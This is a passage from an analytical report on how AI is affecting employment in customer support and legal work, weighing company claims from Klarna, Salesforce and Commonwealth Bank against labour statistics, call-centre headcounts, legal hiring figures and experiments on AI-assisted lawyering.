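In May 2026 Altman told Matt Comyn, the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level white-collar jobs, more of which he had expected AI to eliminate by then (Fortune, 2026). Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, treats this as a retreat from his customer-support prediction, but he doesn't seem to have withdrawn it. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* notes that he has been more direct about customer service than about office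 work in general. The support prediction has no date, so it can't be said to have missed a deadline.

### What AI does to an agent's work

Companies use AI in customer support to suggest replies to human agents or to answer customers directly.

The best-known evidence on the first comes from a 2023 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, one of the experiments behind the 27% saving in Acemoglu's growth estimate. They followed more than 5,000 support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies agents could use or ignore during live chats. Rogelberg reports that the number of customer problems agents resolved per hour rose by 14% on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most, and the most experienced gained little. The researchers attributed this to the software learning from the best agents' conversations and passing their habits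 on to beginners.

In the employment formula, 14% more output per hour means about 12% less labour per problem solved. A centre with 1,000 agents and a constant workload could manage with 877. If customers brought 14% more problems, it would still need all 1,000. The unequal gains could also save the employer money without cutting staff. If a beginner with an assistant works nearly as well as a veteran without one, the employer loses less when veterans leave and can pay less for experience.

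A later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows that AI assistance can make some agents perform worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) sorted agents into five groups by performance and found that, with the AI, the lowest group responded to customers about 12% faster and the middle group about 13% faster, while the top group took about 9% longer. The top group's customers were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes, presumably because the first answer had not solved their problem. A firm that gives everyone the same tool could therefore save less time than the average gain suggests, particularly if its best agents handle the hardest cases.

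AI that answers customers directly handles the easy questions first. Gergely Orosz, a software engineer who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, tested Klarna's assistant shortly after its launch. He reported in *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024) that it replied within 20 seconds, switched to fluent Hungarian, and did not invent anything in 15 minutes of probing. It answered standard questions about payments and orders and passed anything more complicated to a person. Orosz concluded that it could replace most first-line support, the staff who answer routine questions before specialists take over.

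The share of contacts that AI handles overstates the labour it saves, because the easy questions are also the quick ones. Suppose 60 of every 100 contacts take an agent 4 minutes each and the other 40 take 14 minutes each. A bot that takes over all the short ones handles 60% of contacts but saves 30% of the agents' time. The remaining agents spend the whole day on difficult cases, and Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, told Rogelberg that there is a limit to how many of those a person can process.

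Companies were also automating routine support before generative AI. An engineer who had worked at Citibank around 2008 told Orosz that the bank automated 95% of its phone support requests over two years and closed a 7,000-person call centre in Mexico. Older technology would probably have eliminated some of the support jobs that disappeared after 2022.

### Support jobs in the United States

The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that, in the annual BLS survey of employers, the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. This was the largest loss among 18 occupations that BLS had identified as likely to be affected by AI. The number had fallen by almost as much the year before.

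| May | Customer service representatives | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,879,840 | +3.3% |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | −0.7% |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | −4.6% |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | −4.8% |

The occupation shrank by 9.9% over the three years, much faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected. *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (BLS, 2026) projects a loss of 153,700 customer service jobs, or 5.5%, over the whole decade, and cites productivity gains from AI as a reason. The two job totals aren't directly comparable, because the projection includes self-employed people and the annual survey doesn't. In percentage terms, the occupation lost nearly as much in one year as BLS projected for ten. BLS's newer projection, a 5% fall between 2025 and 2035, starts from the lower level and again assumes a slow decline. At the average pace of the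 last three years, the occupation would shrink by about 29% over a decade.

AI may not explain all of the 9.9% decline, because employment in the occupation was already falling before ChatGPT. It peaked at 2.92 million in 2019 and was 1.3% lower in 2022. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, the occupation would have had about 2.84 million workers in May 2025. The actual number was 8.6% below that, which is a reasonable upper limit on the effect of AI if the earlier trend is a fair guide.

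The true effect is probably much smaller. The number of support workers rose by 3.3% in the year to May 2022, at the height of the post-pandemic hiring boom, and some of the later fall may have been a reversal of that growth. The timing also doesn't fit AI well. The survey showed a 4.6% fall in the year to May 2024, when Klarna's assistant had been running for about four months and few companies had anything comparable. Because BLS pools three years of answers, declines show up late in its figures, so this one probably began even earlier. The fall in the following year fits the spread of AI better, but nothing in the survey separates the effect of AI from that of the hiring boom ending.

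### Call centres abroad

Offshoring is the other obvious explanation, since an American company can cut support jobs at home by moving them to Manila. If offshoring explained all of the cuts, call-centre employment worldwide would be stable or rising.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest. The decline started in high-income countries, as would be expected from offshoring, but call centres in middle-income countries have also stalled or shrunk.

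Revelio Labs also compares call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT, but afterwards only the other office work kept growing. This is better evidence that AI caused the fall in call-centre work than the fall alone, because a weak economy or high interest rates should have hurt both kinds of work. The comparison can't exclude causes that affect only call centres, such as clients in rich countries cutting their support budgets, or customers using apps instead of calling. Revelio's data also come largely from online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers don't have.

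The 5.3% drop probably understates the change from the earlier trend, because some growth had been normal for more than a decade. If headcount would otherwise have risen by an illustrative 2% a year, it is now about 10% below where it would have been.

Employment in the Philippines, the largest centre for voice support, seems to contradict all this. Rogelberg cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that call-centre employment there had risen every year from 2016 and nearly doubled to 2 million by 2025. Slok explains the growth by the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. In his account, AI makes each customer contact cheaper, so companies buy many more contacts and employment rises.

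The Philippine numbers are weak evidence. They come from the country's IT and business process association, whose members also do back-office and technical work, so they cover more than call centres. Slok also points out that Philippine unemployment fell from 9% in 2021 to about 4% in March 2026, but the country was recovering from the pandemic, and an industry of 2 million workers is too small for the national rate to be conclusive. If cheaper customer contacts were raising demand enough to offset the labour saved, customer support employment should be growing worldwide, but Revelio's data show it falling. Growth in the Philippines alongside decline elsewhere looks more like work moving to cheaper places.

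AI may be helping to move support work offshore. The economist Emma Harrington told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across borders more easily once software removes the language barrier. She was drawing on an earlier finding by Brynjolfsson that machine translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If an AI tool helps a Filipino agent write like a native speaker, an American agent could lose their job even though the tool replaced no human work. Adding jobs lost to AI to jobs lost to offshoring would therefore count some jobs twice.

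The Philippine industry has become less optimistic. In 2022 it aimed for 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. According to Sellers, it ended 2025 with about 1.9 million workers, expects 1.96 million at the end of 2026, and now forecasts between 1.85 million and 2.14 million for 2028. The bottom of that range is below current employment, so the industry association considers a decline possible. Its president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI adoption, changes in what clients buy and stronger competition from other countries. The 2028 jobs target was an ambition, so missing it by 360,000 to 650,000 doesn't mean AI displaced that many people. But the revision shows that employers in the industry expect much less hiring than they did before ChatGPT.

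Sellers reports that the research firm Cavell expects the number of human agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and calculates that automation will prevent about 1.9 million further jobs. Without automation there would then be 18.7 million agents, so AI and similar tools would have displaced about 10% of that workforce while total employment rose. The estimate comes from a model and depends on its assumption of strong underlying demand. The forecast growth of 2.4% a year also looks doubtful because Revelio finds headcount falling at an increasing rate, even if the two firms count agents differently.

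Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of call centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, moves that raise median pay by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, became the standard example of AI replacing support staff, and later of a company regretting the change, but its own figures don't fit either story well.

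In February 2024 Klarna announced the first month's results of an assistant it had built with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it as highly as human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and got their problem solved in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profits that year.

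The 700 agents worked for outside companies that provided Klarna's support, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in an interview published as CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna normally needed about 3,000 of these agents and now needed a little more than 2,000. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes him as writing that the suppliers employed 200,000 people, so in the short term the agents would work for other clients. Klarna's claim could therefore be accurate even if nobody lost a job. Any loss would appear as slower hiring at the outsourcing companies.

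Taking over two-thirds of the chats replaced the equivalent of about 23% of the agents (700 of 3,000). The second share is smaller partly because agents also handle other kinds of support, such as phone calls, and partly because easy questions take less time. Klarna also seems to have been fairly modest in counting equivalents. If each agent worked about 155 hours a month, handling 2.3 million chats a month at 11 minutes each would have required about 2,700 agents. Seven hundred agents could give each chat a little under three minutes. The 11 minutes may have included waiting, or agents may have handled several chats at once.

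The $40 million works out at about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents, which is high for outsourced labour. Siemiatkowski described the $40 million as the gap between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay. This helps explain the high figure, because a supplier's bill includes managers, offices and profit as well as wages, and a budget for a growing company includes agents it has not yet needed. The Pragmatic Engineer instead assumed that 700 agents at any moment meant 2,100 jobs in three shifts, at $19,000 each, but Siemiatkowski put the reduction at 700 full-time agents.

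Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to figures that the newsletter Fintech Takes took from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. The $37 million fall in 2024 is close to the promised $40 million saving. But costs had already fallen by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant launched, so it is hard to tell how much the assistant added. An AI "co-pilot" that Klarna had already given its agents may account for some of the earlier fall.

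Costs have since risen again. They were $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier, according to Customer Experience Dive, although Klarna said the assistant had saved it $60 million. Klarna (2026) reported costs of $58 million for the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier. Revenue grew by 27% over that year, so support took a smaller share of it. But the number of active customers grew by only 8%, so service and operations cost about 5% more per customer. The cost per customer would normally fall if a company were steadily replacing agents with much cheaper software.

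#### The return to human agents

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising support and that the result was "lower quality". Finextra reported that Klarna was testing a group of remote agents in an "Uber-type of setup", and that Siemiatkowski wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a human. The new jobs were contract-based and aimed mainly at students and people in rural areas, according to City AM's *Klarna's AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*.

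News coverage often described this as Klarna abandoning AI. Klarna denied that it was "reversing", and the evidence mostly supports that denial. By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700. Klarna didn't publish how many people it hired, but its test group of contract workers probably numbered far fewer than 700. However, the assistant's workload grew by only 22% in nearly two years, which isn't rapid progress. Klarna's active customers increased by 32% in the last year alone, so the assistant's share of support work may not have risen.

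Customer Experience Dive says that Klarna had laid off support staff who knew the business well, which conflicts with Siemiatkowski's statement that Klarna employed no support agents. In the same article, Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and that the AI could not handle more complicated questions. Klarna maintained that satisfaction had not dropped. Leggett's account and Klarna's could both be true if most customers had easy questions and were satisfied, since an average score would hide the dissatisfaction of the few with difficult problems.

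#### The shrinking payroll

Separately, Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to figures from the company's filing published by Banking Dive. Klarna (2026) reported that headcount fell by 49% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025, which leaves about 2,820 employees, while revenue grew by 104%.

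Siemiatkowski says the decline in staff happened through attrition. Klarna stopped recruiting in 2023, except for engineers, and largely stopped replacing people who left. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*, found no plans for layoffs. Munis (2026) reports in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that about 20% of staff leave each year, which is enough to explain the whole decline.

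| End of year | Klarna's employees | If 20% left each year and nobody replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | 5,527 |
| 2023 | 4,352 | 4,422 |
| 2024 | 3,422 | 3,537 |
| 2025 | about 2,820 | 2,830 |

The match shows that Klarna needed no mass layoffs to halve its staff, but not whether AI made the reduction possible. Klarna's revenue doubled over the same period, which makes it a stronger case than IBM's back office, where outsiders can't tell how the work is going. But Hogg points to lower interest rates, which help a lender, and to the many technology companies whose revenue per employee rose simply because they had overhired in the pandemic. Klarna also sold its checkout business in 2024. All of the statements about AI came from Klarna while it was preparing to list its shares, which it did in September 2025.

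The size of the claimed decline also depends on the starting point. Munis writes that Klarna had more than 7,000 employees in 2022. That figure probably predates the layoffs of about 800 people that year, which Siemiatkowski attributed to a change in investor sentiment and said were separate from AI. Measuring the decline from 7,000 therefore credits AI with cuts it didn't cause.

Siemiatkowski had talked since 2024 about a workforce of 2,000 but declined to set a deadline. In early 2026 he set one, saying Klarna would have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, again without layoffs. At 20% attrition and with no replacements, Klarna would get there in two years. Taking until 2030 implies that it will refill about half the vacancies and shrink much more slowly than it did last time. Unlike many forecasts about AI and jobs, this one can be checked, because it gives a number and a date for a specific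 workforce and Klarna publishes its headcount.

### Salesforce

In a podcast published at the end of August 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said he had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that AI agents had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations and people a similar number, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

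Many headlines reported this as 4,000 layoffs, though Benioff had called it a "rebalance". Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with the company's products, found no filing or press release confirming layoffs on that scale. Salesforce told the site that it was getting fewer support cases, had stopped refilling support engineers' posts, and had moved "hundreds" of people into sales, professional services and similar work.

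Those statements don't explain most of the reduction. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, more than 3,000 people left support in some other way. Attrition could account for that over several years, but hardly over the eight months between the launch of the AI service and the interview, because that would take a yearly attrition rate of about 50%. Either the fall from 9,000 began earlier, or Salesforce let people go, or the 9,000 included contractors.

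The fall in costs doesn't match the fall in headcount either. TechRepublic's *Salesforce 'Needs Less Heads,' So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* reports that support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025, while the stated headcount fell by 44%. Part of the difference could be timing, since people who left in July were on the payroll for half the year. Lower-paid staff may also have left first, or the AI itself may be expensive.

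Salesforce sells its AI system, Agentforce, to other companies, so Benioff had a reason to make its effect sound large. A former employee accused him of lying and wrote that the product wasn't ready. Mitchell notes that ServiceNow, a Salesforce competitor, reportedly resolved 75% of support queries without a human agent and kept its headcount steady. If both accounts are accurate, the company that automated more cut fewer jobs. Whether automation reduces jobs would then depend on what managers did with the time it saved.

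### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told Australia's Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, a decision it later publicly reversed. Half were customer service jobs that a new AI voice bot on the bank's inquiry line had made unnecessary, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching its staff.

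The union's members disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national industrial tribunal. In August the bank dropped the plan and let the 45 people choose whether to stay, move to another job or leave voluntarily. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, quotes the bank's admission that the assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant.

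Forty-five jobs are too few to affect any statistic, and the error was more likely to come to light because a union had a tribunal case. But any company could easily make the same error. The bank counted the calls that the bot took and assumed that the number of other calls would stay the same. In the employment formula, it measured the change in labour per unit but left out the change in output. A forecaster who multiplies a company's automation rate by its number of staff makes the same error.

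### Gartner's forecast four years on

Gartner's 2022 forecast that one in ten support contacts would be handled without a person is now due. Testing it properly would take a worldwide count of support contacts and of how many ended without a person. Companies that publicize their results report much higher shares, with about half of conversations at Salesforce and two-thirds of chats at Klarna. These companies are enthusiasts, so their results are weak evidence about an average insurer or airline. Still, one in ten looks reasonable and may turn out too low, and Gartner made the forecast before generative AI was on the market.

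The predicted $80 billion saving looks too high. At $20,000 an agent, it is 23.5% of the wage bill, but headcount has fallen by only 5.3% from its peak. Both figures could be right only if the amount of support work had grown by about 24%, which would mean that companies used most of the labour they saved to serve more customers. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume in four years. Even if AI fully automated another 8.4% of interactions, and every remaining agent had an assistant that raised their productivity by the 14% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, the saving would be about $67 billion, and many agents do not have such a tool.

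Gartner itself has become more cautious about cost. In January 2026 it predicted that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolved, more than many offshore human agents cost today. Sellers quotes its analyst Patrick Quinlan, who expects full automation to be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations". If an agent works 160 hours a month and resolves six problems an hour, the wages in Rogelberg come to about $3 per problem for an American and between 25 cents and $2 for a Filipino. At $3, AI would cost about as much as American agents and more than Filipino ones, so companies trying to save money would have more reason to send work abroad than to automate it.

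The prediction depends on the price of AI staying high. Altman told the Federal Reserve audience that the cost of a given level of AI had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years and would probably keep falling as fast. At that rate, the computing cost of an answer would soon be negligible. But suppliers might not pass on the saving, and a model uses far more computing to work through a complicated complaint in many steps than to state a refund policy. If the price falls well below $1 per problem, AI would be cheaper than most offshore agents too. The Philippine industry's 1.9 million workers would then be much more exposed than its 2028 forecast allows for.

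## Legal work: the predictions and what happened

The early forecasts singled out law. Within twelve days in March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, a group of economists ranked legal services as the industry most exposed to language models, and Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal work. More than three years later, customer support employment has fallen, but the American legal industry employs more people than ever.

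### The 44% estimate

Journalists disagreed about what the 44% measured. 3 Geeks' *44% of Investment Bankers Think They Can Make Lots of Money* (2023), a post on a legal industry blog, collected reports that AI would automate 44% of legal "tasks", "work" or "positions". "Positions" is wrong, but Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman had encouraged that reading with a chart title that began "Replacement in Legal and Administrative Fields". The chart showed the share of jobs in each field above their illustrative 50% cut-off. Matuschak, in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, reads it as showing that about 40% of US legal jobs would disappear.

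The 44% is also hard to reproduce. The blog 3 Geeks looked up O*NET's difficulty levels for lawyers in the 13 work activities that Goldman counted as open to automation. Only three are within Goldman's limit of 4, which is 7.7% of all 39 activities. Counting everything below 5 raises the share to 17.9%. Including all 13 would raise it only to 33%, so the rest must come from Goldman's weighting, which the bank did not publish in full. Some weighting is reasonable, because lawyers spend far more of their day processing information than operating vehicles. The blog's lower figures ignore this, so they are not better estimates. The blog also complains that O*NET's ratings for lawyers came from only 31 people, but this matters less than the missing details of Goldman's weighting.

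Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, estimated exposure to AI using crowd-sourced ratings of how closely language modelling relates to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. Legal services was the fourth most exposed industry when they counted ten kinds of AI, and the most exposed when they counted only language models. Their list of the 20 most exposed occupations included judges and law teachers but not lawyers. The industry probably ranks so high because almost everyone in a law firm, including the secretaries, works with text.

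### The bar exam

GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers that is half multiple choice and half essays. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* put the model in the 90th percentile of test-takers, up from the 10th for its predecessor. One of the researchers called the technology a possible "force multiplier" that could bring legal services to people who could not afford a lawyer. Others took the result as a warning about jobs. Deloitte's *Generative AI* (2023), a guide for corporate legal departments, cited the result alongside the 44% figure and repeated an AI provider's forecast that the technology would match a paralegal within a year and an average lawyer within five.

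Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the percentile to a score chart from Illinois. The exam's administrators publish no official percentiles, and the chart came from a February sitting, when most candidates are retaking an exam they failed in July. GPT-4's score, 298 out of 400, was at around the 68th percentile in July. Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among those who passed, or about the 15th among those who passed when only the essays were counted. The original researchers rejected the lower figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

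Martínez is right that repeat candidates are a poor stand-in for lawyers, but correcting the comparison does little to settle the question about jobs. If the exam measured lawyers' daily work, software that matched the median new lawyer at a tiny fraction of the cost would be a serious threat. But the exam tests general legal knowledge, mostly without clients, disputed facts or local law. It is more useful to know how well today's models, which are far more capable than GPT-4, do on actual legal tasks.

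### What AI can do, task by task

Legal research is the most common use of AI in law firms. In a survey reported by the NY Daily Record (2026), 80% of respondents used AI for it. The testing company Vals AI gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist products and a control group of lawyers. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers and within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

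A higher average does not make the answers safe to use unchecked. AI World (2026) cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which the research product Lexis+ AI gave false or unsupported information 17% of the time. At that rate, a lawyer who relied on ten unchecked answers would have an 84% chance of using at least one bad one. Newer tools probably do better, but even if only one answer in a hundred were invented, a lawyer would still have to check them.

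**Document review.** In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for courts that decide debt cases in which the defendant never responds. The assistant checks the file against seven legal requirements and shows the passages that support each conclusion. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement.

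The Los Angeles courthouse that helped design the assistant handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. That is 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job, so the assistant would save about a quarter of one person's time. Research assistants who applied the full checklist took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, all the cases would take about 7,000 hours without AI. If the assistant saved the same share of time, they would take 5,200 hours with it, still more than double what the court spends now. The court has a reason to spend the extra time, because Worledge and colleagues found that 4% of the judgments they audited should not have been granted.

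How much time AI saves also depends on the kind of help it gives. *Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, found in an experiment with 206 law students that AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30%. Worledge and colleagues note that AI summaries of the same documents saved no time.

**Drafting.** *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools and found clear improvements in quality too. Its 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent, a legal product that retrieves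 sources before it answers. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. That would mean 33% to 57% less time if the whole gain came from speed, but the time saved is smaller if the measure also credits better work. Students also have less to lose from a mistake than a lawyer whose client will sign the contract.

Long assignments are harder for AI. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built a benchmark of more than 1,200 tasks modelled on law firm work and graded on 75,000 criteria. In May 2026 the best models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks (Baruo, 2026, *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*). But to pass a task, a model had to meet all of its criteria, about 60 per task. A model that met each one 96% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 9% of tasks. The drafts may therefore be nearly right, and a lawyer could finish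 such drafts much faster than starting from nothing, but firms could not send them out unread.

**Advice.** Advising a client means applying the law to particular facts and judging which risks are worth taking. Midwest Frontier AI describes a 2026 trial with about 100 Minnesota law students, in which one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset and the other used it only to edit the final version. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students who used AI early did better later, even without it. This result is evidence against the worry that AI stops juniors from learning to reason, at least over the length of an experiment. The trial didn't test whether clients would accept advice with no lawyer behind it.

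The evidence on courtroom work comes from interviews, not experiments. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in public defence for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* The interviewees saw the most potential for AI in sifting evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and the least in representing defendants in court and planning a defence. They may be inclined to think their own work needs a person, but courts also generally require anyone who represents someone else to have a licence.

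Lawyers remain responsible for work that goes out under their name, even if AI wrote it, so they have more to check when AI writes more. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) covers a study that asked respondents what would increase their use of AI. The most common answer, chosen by 35%, was making its output easier to verify, while 21% chose greater accuracy.

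### Why saving time hasn't reduced employment

Mistakes can cost lawyers money and end their careers. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A client can also sue for malpractice, and a state bar can suspend a lawyer's licence. Software can't be held responsible in these ways, but that doesn't protect every legal job, since one lawyer could sign off the work of an AI that replaced three juniors.

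Hourly billing also gives firms a reason not to save time. If AI cuts the work on a contract from ten hours to six, a firm charging $500 an hour loses $2,000 unless it raises its rate, charges a fixed fee or finds other work for those four hours. Nearly 60% of corporate lawyers who hire outside firms saw no noticeable savings from those firms' use of AI, according to the blog Smart Legal AI (2026). Among the 40% who did, only 13% could point to fewer billable hours, or about 5% of the whole group.

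LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that the firm gives juniors 400 hours for this, roughly a fifth of what a large firm usually expects a junior to bill in a year. A firm planning to do without juniors would be unlikely to give them that much time to learn AI, though it may plan to need fewer of them later. Some clients are pushing back, and the article also reports that AT&T is cutting its list of outside firms.

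Client demand matters most, because its growth can completely offset the effect of labour savings on employment. If lawyers use AI for half of Goldman's 44% and save a third of the time on that work, each piece of legal work needs about 7% less labour. Legal employment in May 2026 was 7.6% higher than five years earlier, according to The Law Reporters' *US Legal Sector Employment Hits Record High in May* (2026). Employment could have risen that much despite the labour saving if demand grew by about 16% over those five years, or 3% a year, which is not an extraordinary rate. Rising employment therefore rules out a collapse in legal jobs but cannot show that AI has saved no labour.

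### Lawyers, paralegals and secretaries

American legal services employed 1,245,200 people in July 2026, 21,700 (1.8%) more than a year earlier, according to Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*. Employment across the whole economy fell that month. Legal employment reached another record in October after a gain of 2,400 jobs, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*. The growth is unusual for the industry. Its peak before the Great Recession was just under 1.18 million jobs in May 2007, according to Best Law Firms' *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records*, so about a third of the net gain since then came in the year to July 2026.

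The payroll totals do not separate lawyers from secretaries, so hiring of one could hide cuts to the other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gives separate figures for lawyers and paralegals in its ten-year projections. Its *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) covers 2023 to 2033 and states that AI could greatly raise productivity in legal services by reducing the time spent on document review. The 2024 to 2034 projections for lawyers are in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and those for paralegals are in the BLS's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*.

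| | Lawyers | Paralegals and legal assistants | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2023 | 859,000 | 366,200 | |
| Projected for 2033 | 903,300 (+5.2%) | 370,500 (+1.2%) | +4.0% |
| Jobs in 2024 | 864,800 | 376,200 | |
| Projected for 2034 | 900,700 (+4.2%) | 376,800 (+0.2%) | +3.1% |

The BLS cut its growth projection for lawyers by about a percentage point, but it cut the projection for all occupations by nearly as much, so the change is weak evidence about AI's effect on legal work in particular.

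The outlook for paralegals has worsened more. South University's *US. Bureau of Labor Statistics on Paralegals and Assistants* reports that an earlier round, for 2022 to 2032, projected growth of about 4%, in line with other occupations. Actual employment nevertheless rose by 10,000, or 2.7%, between 2023 and 2024, passing the level the BLS had projected for 2033. Part of the rise may be noise or old survey answers, but the first year showed no sign of the projected slowdown.

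Legal secretaries have the worst outlook, and Careery's *Will AI Replace Lawyers* gives a projected decline of 10%. A decline of that size could happen without generative AI, since lawyers had been typing their own documents and managing their own calendars for years before ChatGPT.

Paralegals and legal secretaries are also among the 18 occupations that the BLS identified as likely to be affected by AI. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* reports that employment in the group fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, or by 1.6% without medical secretaries. The 17 remaining occupations employ roughly 9 million people, so a 1.6% decline is about 145,000 jobs. Customer service representatives account for 130,180 of those lost jobs, so the other 16 occupations, including the two legal ones, barely shrank as a group.

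### New law graduates

The case that AI is displacing junior lawyers rests mainly on hiring at large firms. They hired about 540 fewer people from the Class of 2025 than from the previous class, a fall of 7.5% to 6,588. Mehta reports that this was the first decline at firms with more than 500 lawyers since the Class of 2014. In a separate survey of 141 firms, experienced hires outnumbered entry-level hires by 3,296 to 3,039 in 2025. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) links the fall to AI and gives the example of Cooley, a large firm recruiting for 14 technology positions. The argument is plausible because juniors at these firms do much of the research and review that AI handles best.

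Law graduates as a whole did well. *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026), from NALP, the association that tracks their careers, reports that 92.8% had jobs ten months after graduation, the second-highest rate on record. A record 84.6% had jobs that require or anticipate bar admission, and the median salary rose 5.3% to $100,000.

The class found about 2,700 fewer jobs than its predecessor, but Leipold points out in *The Job Market for New Law Grads* that it was also smaller. The number of graduates fell by 7.0% and the number of jobs they found fell by 7.7%. If jobs had also fallen by 7.0%, the class would have found about 250 more. The federal government hired about 400 fewer graduates, so its hiring cuts are more than enough to explain the gap.

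Leipold's reply is less convincing for the largest firms. Their hiring fell almost exactly in line with the size of the class, but a firm that wants 100 new lawyers can still find them in a class of 36,000. Some evidence does suggest that supply matters. The Class of 2024 had about 3,700 more graduates than the previous class and still achieved a record employment rate (NALP, 2025), so employers seem to have hired more when more candidates were available.

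The recruitment calendar is a stronger reason not to blame AI. Large firms choose most of their new lawyers about two years before those lawyers start work, by recruiting students for summer placements that lead to permanent offers. They picked much of the Class of 2025 in 2023, when few firms had any experience with generative AI. If firms cut hiring because of the tools of 2025 and 2026, the cuts would show up mostly from the Class of 2027 onwards. The figures for the Class of 2025 are therefore weak evidence either way on whether AI is displacing junior lawyers.

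### Cuts to support staff

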